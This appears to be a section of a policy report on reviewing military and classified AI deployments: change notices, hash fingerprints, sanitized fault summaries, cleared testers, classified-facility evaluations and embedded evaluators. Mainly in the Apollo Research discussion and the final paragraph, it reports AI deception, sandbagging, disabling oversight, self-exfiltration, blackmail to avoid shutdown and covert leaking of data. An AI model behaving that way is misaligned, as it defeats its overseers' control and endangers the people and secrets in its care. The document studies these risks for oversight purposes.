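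Even published inquiries can be incomplete. The surveillance report published in 2009 was a short unclassified version. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) says it released a fuller account, with parts still blacked out, only after *The New York Times* sued.

Failures of classified AI may be harder still to discover. The A-12 had a date for its first flight, and everyone involved could see that it missed it. If a model gives an analyst a target's old position and a strike hits the wrong place, investigators may blame poor intelligence or human error. To count the case as an AI failure, they would need a reason to suspect the model and a record of its output.

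## Ways to review a system without opening every secret

Giving every reviewer access to every secret would close most access gaps but defeat the purpose of compartments. Several narrower remedies would give reviewers only part of what they need to know, and they address different causes of an access gap: no clearance, no need-to-know, no notice of a change, or no permission to pass information on.

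| Remedy | Cause it could remove | Main cost | Who could block it | Public record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change, without reasons | No notice | The pattern of notices may reveal activity | Pentagon, integrator | Unclear, because much of the contract wording is secret |
| Fingerprints of model versions | No notice, for the files they cover | Little time or money | Whoever runs the classified network | Routine for ordinary software |
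| Summary at a lower classification | No permission to pass information on | Lost detail, staff time | The agency that classified the information | Common in government audits |
| Cleared safety researchers | No clearance; no need-to-know if the contract covers monitoring | Slow vetting, more people who could leak | Contracting agency, holder of the information | OpenAI has promised them |
| Testing in a classified facility | No permission to take secrets to outside experts | Scarce experts and approved computers | The agency in charge, or a developer that withholds its model | Nuclear tests of Claude from 2024 |
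| Reviewer across compartments | No need-to-know; no notice if access is automatic | One leak exposes much more | Access offices, Secretary of Defense | A Pentagon intelligence overseer has similar rights |
| Outside evaluators inside the developer | None, for the deployed system | Risk to commercial secrets | The developer; the Pentagon for classified work | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 |

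### Notices and fingerprints

A contract could require whoever modifies a system to tell the developer that it has changed, without explaining the change. In the earlier example, the developer's safety lead might receive the message "data sources changed on 3 March". The lead would not learn about the sensor database, but would know that the old test results might no longer apply. The lead could then suggest tests for the Pentagon to repeat.

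Sending the message would take an engineer a few minutes, so it would cause little delay. The security risk is harder to judge. A burst of notices from one command could suggest that an operation was coming, an example of what DefenseScoop calls the "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary works out a secret from harmless pieces of information. The Pentagon could hide the timing by sending one notice on a fixed day each month, even if nothing had changed, but the safety lead might then hear about a dangerous change several weeks late. A fixed schedule would also not protect an unacknowledged programme, because any notice would reveal that the programme used the model.

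The contract papers released so far do not show whether any developer has a right to such notices, partly because the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's amendment. Even a developer with that right would depend on somebody remembering to send the notice.

A developer can check a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number computed from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same number, and a changed file almost certainly produces a different one.

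Suppose a model has four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy fingerprint could multiply each weight by its position, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is (12 × 1) + (7 × 2) + (30 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 136, so the fingerprint is 39, which the developer records on delivery. If somebody later changes the third weight to 31, the sum becomes 139 and the fingerprint 42. The developer can tell from the new fingerprint that the file has changed, without seeing the file. But the developer can't tell from the two fingerprints how much the model has changed, or whether it behaves better or worse.

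This toy version is easy to defeat, since the weights 14, 6, 30 and 5 also give 39. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and is designed so that nobody can, in practice, find two files that give the same result.

| Change to the delivered system | Fingerprint of the weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Government compresses the weights to fit a smaller computer | Different | Perhaps almost the same |
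| Government fine-tunes the model to refuse less | Different | Possibly very different |
| Integrator loosens a filter | Same | Different |
| Engineer connects the sensor database | Same | Wrong positions when the database is slow |

To catch the looser filter, the operator would also need to fingerprint the filter settings, and ideally the instructions and the list of tools. The developer would then know which part had changed. This works badly for a document library that changes every day, because its fingerprint would change too and the developer would soon ignore it.

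Fingerprints of small files can also leak information. If a filter has 20 on-off settings, there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions of the file. Somebody who knew the file's format could compute the fingerprint of every version on a laptop, find the one that matched the real fingerprint, and learn which topics the military had unblocked. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. It must use the same random number each time, or the fingerprint will change even when the settings haven't changed.

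The developer also has to trust the report, since an operator hiding a change could send the old number again. Fingerprints are therefore more reliable for catching changes an operator forgot to report than changes an operator is hiding. They would also help after an accident, because a dated log would show which version was running, provided somebody had kept a copy of that version.

### Summaries that leave out the secret

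A useful fault report may need very little secret information. In the example, the engineer's report could omit the sensor readings and still include the sentence, "When a connected data source responds slowly, the model may present an old value as current." The safety lead could reproduce the fault with a public database of bus positions and a deliberately slow connection, then order a correction, without anyone needing a new clearance.

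An official with authority over the information would still have to approve the summary, and might refuse because an enemy who knew about the fault could try to slow the real database down. The author would also need to understand the model well enough to keep the right details. An author who thought the slow response was irrelevant might report only that the model "sometimes gives inaccurate positions", which would be safe to release but almost useless.

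The government has plenty of experience with this kind of writing, such as GAO's report on weapon flaws and the inspectors general's report on the surveillance programme. Readers find it harder to judge a conclusion when they cannot see the evidence.

Commercial secrecy creates the same problem, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

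METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A summary of a classified test could include a similar table to show a safety lead how much was missing. This would not always be possible, since METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

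### Clearance without expertise

A cleared safety researcher could read the engineer's full report and ask questions, which is better than reading a summary. OpenAI has promised to involve such researchers, but many specialists cannot get clearances, and those who can may wait a long time. This makes it tempting to rely on people who already have clearances.

Microsoft had cleared American staff, called "digital escorts", supervise engineers from around the world, including China, who worked on Pentagon computer systems. It did this for maintenance rather than safety review, because the Pentagon required people who handled sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced skills.

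Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in August 2025 that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust". He said the arrangement was designed to comply with contracting rules but had "exposed the department to unacceptable risk". The letter was a warning, less serious than a notice that could lead to a contract's termination. The Pentagon also opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

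ProPublica's finding is good evidence that an arrangement can satisfy the access rules without providing much oversight, though it does not establish that an engineer did any damage. An escort who does not understand a command cannot tell whether it repairs a system or opens it to an intruder. Similarly, a cleared official with no experience of language models could read all of the engineer's report and not realise that the cause lay in the model's training.

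A safety team could try the opposite arrangement, in which experts without clearance write the tests and a cleared tester runs them on the classified system. The tester might send back only "pass" or "fail" for each test. A hundred such results would reveal far less than a hundred full answers, though an official would still have to approve their release. As with the digital escorts, the tester would need enough expertise to check that the test software was not sending secrets out.

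### Tests inside classified facilities

When classified information cannot leave a secure site, it may be easier to bring the model there. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Its specialists tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The pilot later expanded to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, in a top secret environment.

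Anthropic could not have done this work alone, because judging whether an answer would help a weapon designer requires secret knowledge of weapon design. The agency could use that knowledge without giving it to the company. Anthropic did not publish the results, but said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

The pilot shows that a developer and a secretive agency can test a model together. It is weaker evidence that such testing would work for military modifications, because the specialists checked whether people could misuse a commercial model rather than examining a system that an integrator had altered. The Pentagon could test altered systems the same way, by running a developer's standard tests in a classified facility. This would require approved computers, cleared testers and the developer's cooperation.

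In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms.

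By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the centre does not have to employ every kind of specialist itself.

The agreements cover assessment before and after deployment, but NIST's announcement does not mention changes made by an integrator or a military unit. If nobody told the centre about the sensor database, its evaluators would know no more about it than the safety lead.

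The centre has also become less open. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that political pressure could change or suppress findings, while others thought closer ties to the President might bring the centre more money and influence.

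The standards for some federal AI tests are now secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, completed in August, that gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. The benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models it covers are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models to pass them. But outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are, and a developer's staff without clearances may be unable to learn exactly what their model got wrong.

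### Apollo Research's proposals

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, suggests what national security agencies should test for and how to attach consequences to the results. It focuses mainly on "scheming", in which a model pursues goals that people did not intend and hides its aims or abilities. The paper starts from two qualities that Pentagon policy already requires. A system should be reliable, meaning it dependably does what it is designed to do, and governable, meaning people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

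Testers would examine reliability by looking for eight kinds of behaviour, including deliberate lying, intentionally poor performance in a test, and attempts by a model to disable oversight or copy its own weights to another computer. Pistillo and Stix compare this to a background check, because a test can find signs of unreliability but cannot prove that a model is reliable. A human team would examine governability by playing the part of a misaligned model and trying to defeat the monitoring, approval steps and access limits around it.

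The tests would start in a controlled setting. Models that did well would move on to realistic trials, limited at first to unclassified information and low-stakes work such as document automation. If a monitor noticed something suspicious during a trial, testers would take the case back to the laboratory, where they could run thousands of simulations to see what the model might have done next.

Agencies would set acceptable failure rates before testing began, so that officials could not adjust the pass mark to fit the results. For some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero, which no number of tests can prove. By the earlier calculation, even showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Pistillo and Stix accept that researchers cannot yet set a precise threshold for scheming, and would use the rates to identify clearly unacceptable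 models.

Pistillo and Stix's most practical idea is to include the failure rates in the "success metrics" agreed in Pentagon prototype contracts. The Pentagon's deals of July 2025 were for prototypes, and a company can win a larger production contract if an official decides that its prototype has met those metrics. A developer whose model failed would therefore lose the chance of the larger contract. The Pentagon could add the rates without waiting for new guidance, but the officials choosing them would be under pressure to deploy models quickly.

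The recommendations do not specify who must be told when somebody later modifies a system. A developer could win a production contract with a model that passed every test, and somebody could give that model new instructions the following week. But the early trials on unclassified information would help with the access gap, because a developer's uncleared staff could take part and see the raw results. Pistillo and Stix also point out that models built specially for the government will probably never be released, so outside researchers will not get a later chance to find their faults. Apollo evaluates models and offers monitoring software, so it could gain business if agencies adopted its advice.

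### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo and other evaluators have also been gaining access to the developers themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise from its use inside the company or depend on the procedures and controls around it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

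On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

METR conducted its earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under considerably different terms. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

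OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control.

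OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators in a commentary on the announcement, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

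Neither company is publicly known to have extended its evaluators' access to classified deployments. In wording that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use", which does not describe a system running for the Pentagon.

Even full employee-level access would probably reveal little about such a system. Anthropic's employees cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so an evaluator with the same access could not either. Some cleared OpenAI staff may see more, but an evaluator would need a clearance and a need-to-know for the same access. The Pentagon would decide whether to grant these, whatever OpenAI had agreed.

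The evaluators could still do useful work on the developer's side of the network. They could check that the company delivered the same model it tested and had someone ready to act on a fault report. They might also address the government's fear that a developer could poison a model during training, because an outsider who had watched the training would be better able to notice this than a tester who received only the finished model. This would reassure the Pentagon only if the evaluators had access to the training of government versions, and neither company has announced that they do.

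One of Apollo's terms with OpenAI would be worth copying in classified reviews. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A government tester with the same right could report that a programme had withheld part of a system, so officials would know not to treat the test as complete. In an unacknowledged programme, the tester might have to limit that report to people who already had access.

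### The risk of another leak

Security officers have a serious objection to most forms of wider access, because every reviewer is another person who might leak. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, independently of everyone else. If 200 people have access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1 per cent. Adding one more person raises it to 18.2 per cent. If only five people have access, adding a sixth raises the chance from about 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. Both increases are small, but the second raises the existing risk by a fifth. The objection is therefore strongest in the most restricted programmes, where outside review is also hardest to obtain.

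Giving one reviewer access to every compartment can lead to fewer leaks on average than dividing access among several reviewers. In the earlier example of ten compartments, it took at least six reviewers, with five compartments each, to cover all 45 pairs. On the same assumptions, those six would leak an average of 6 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.03 compartments a year. One reviewer with access to all ten would leak an average of 0.01, and could also examine combinations of three or more modifications.

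The average does not show the worst case, in which the single reviewer is a spy and compromises all ten compartments at once, along with the connections between them. A security officer could reasonably prefer a higher chance of a limited loss. One person also could not test every system, but they could read the records of changes and send instructions to testers with narrower access. For example, the reviewer could ask the tester in the Strike compartment to repeat a test with a slow data source, without mentioning the sensor database. The Pentagon's intelligence overseer already has this kind of access, but only to intelligence work.

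Other remedies avoid much of the objection by sharing less information. A fingerprint or a one-line notice gives the developer a warning without adding anyone to an access list. A reviewer who works inside a classified facility can be barred from taking copies away. Josh Wallin, the think-tank analyst, told DefenseScoop that the vast majority of information is often not sensitive enough for misclassification to be worrying, which suggests officials could release summaries of many fault reports at little risk. He also warned that an adversary might obtain shared information through a partner with weaker cybersecurity, so the Pentagon would have to consider how well a developer protected even a summary.

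An enemy can still find a fault that is withheld from reviewers. The model could also leak secrets itself. Pistillo and Stix warn that a scheming model with access to classified systems might covertly send confidential data to the press or to company staff without clearances. They cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves to outside computers or blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Nobody has publicly reported such behaviour on a classified network. But a model can have access to more documents than any one analyst. Officials deciding whether to add a reviewer should consider both the chance that the reviewer would cause a leak and the chance that they would catch one.
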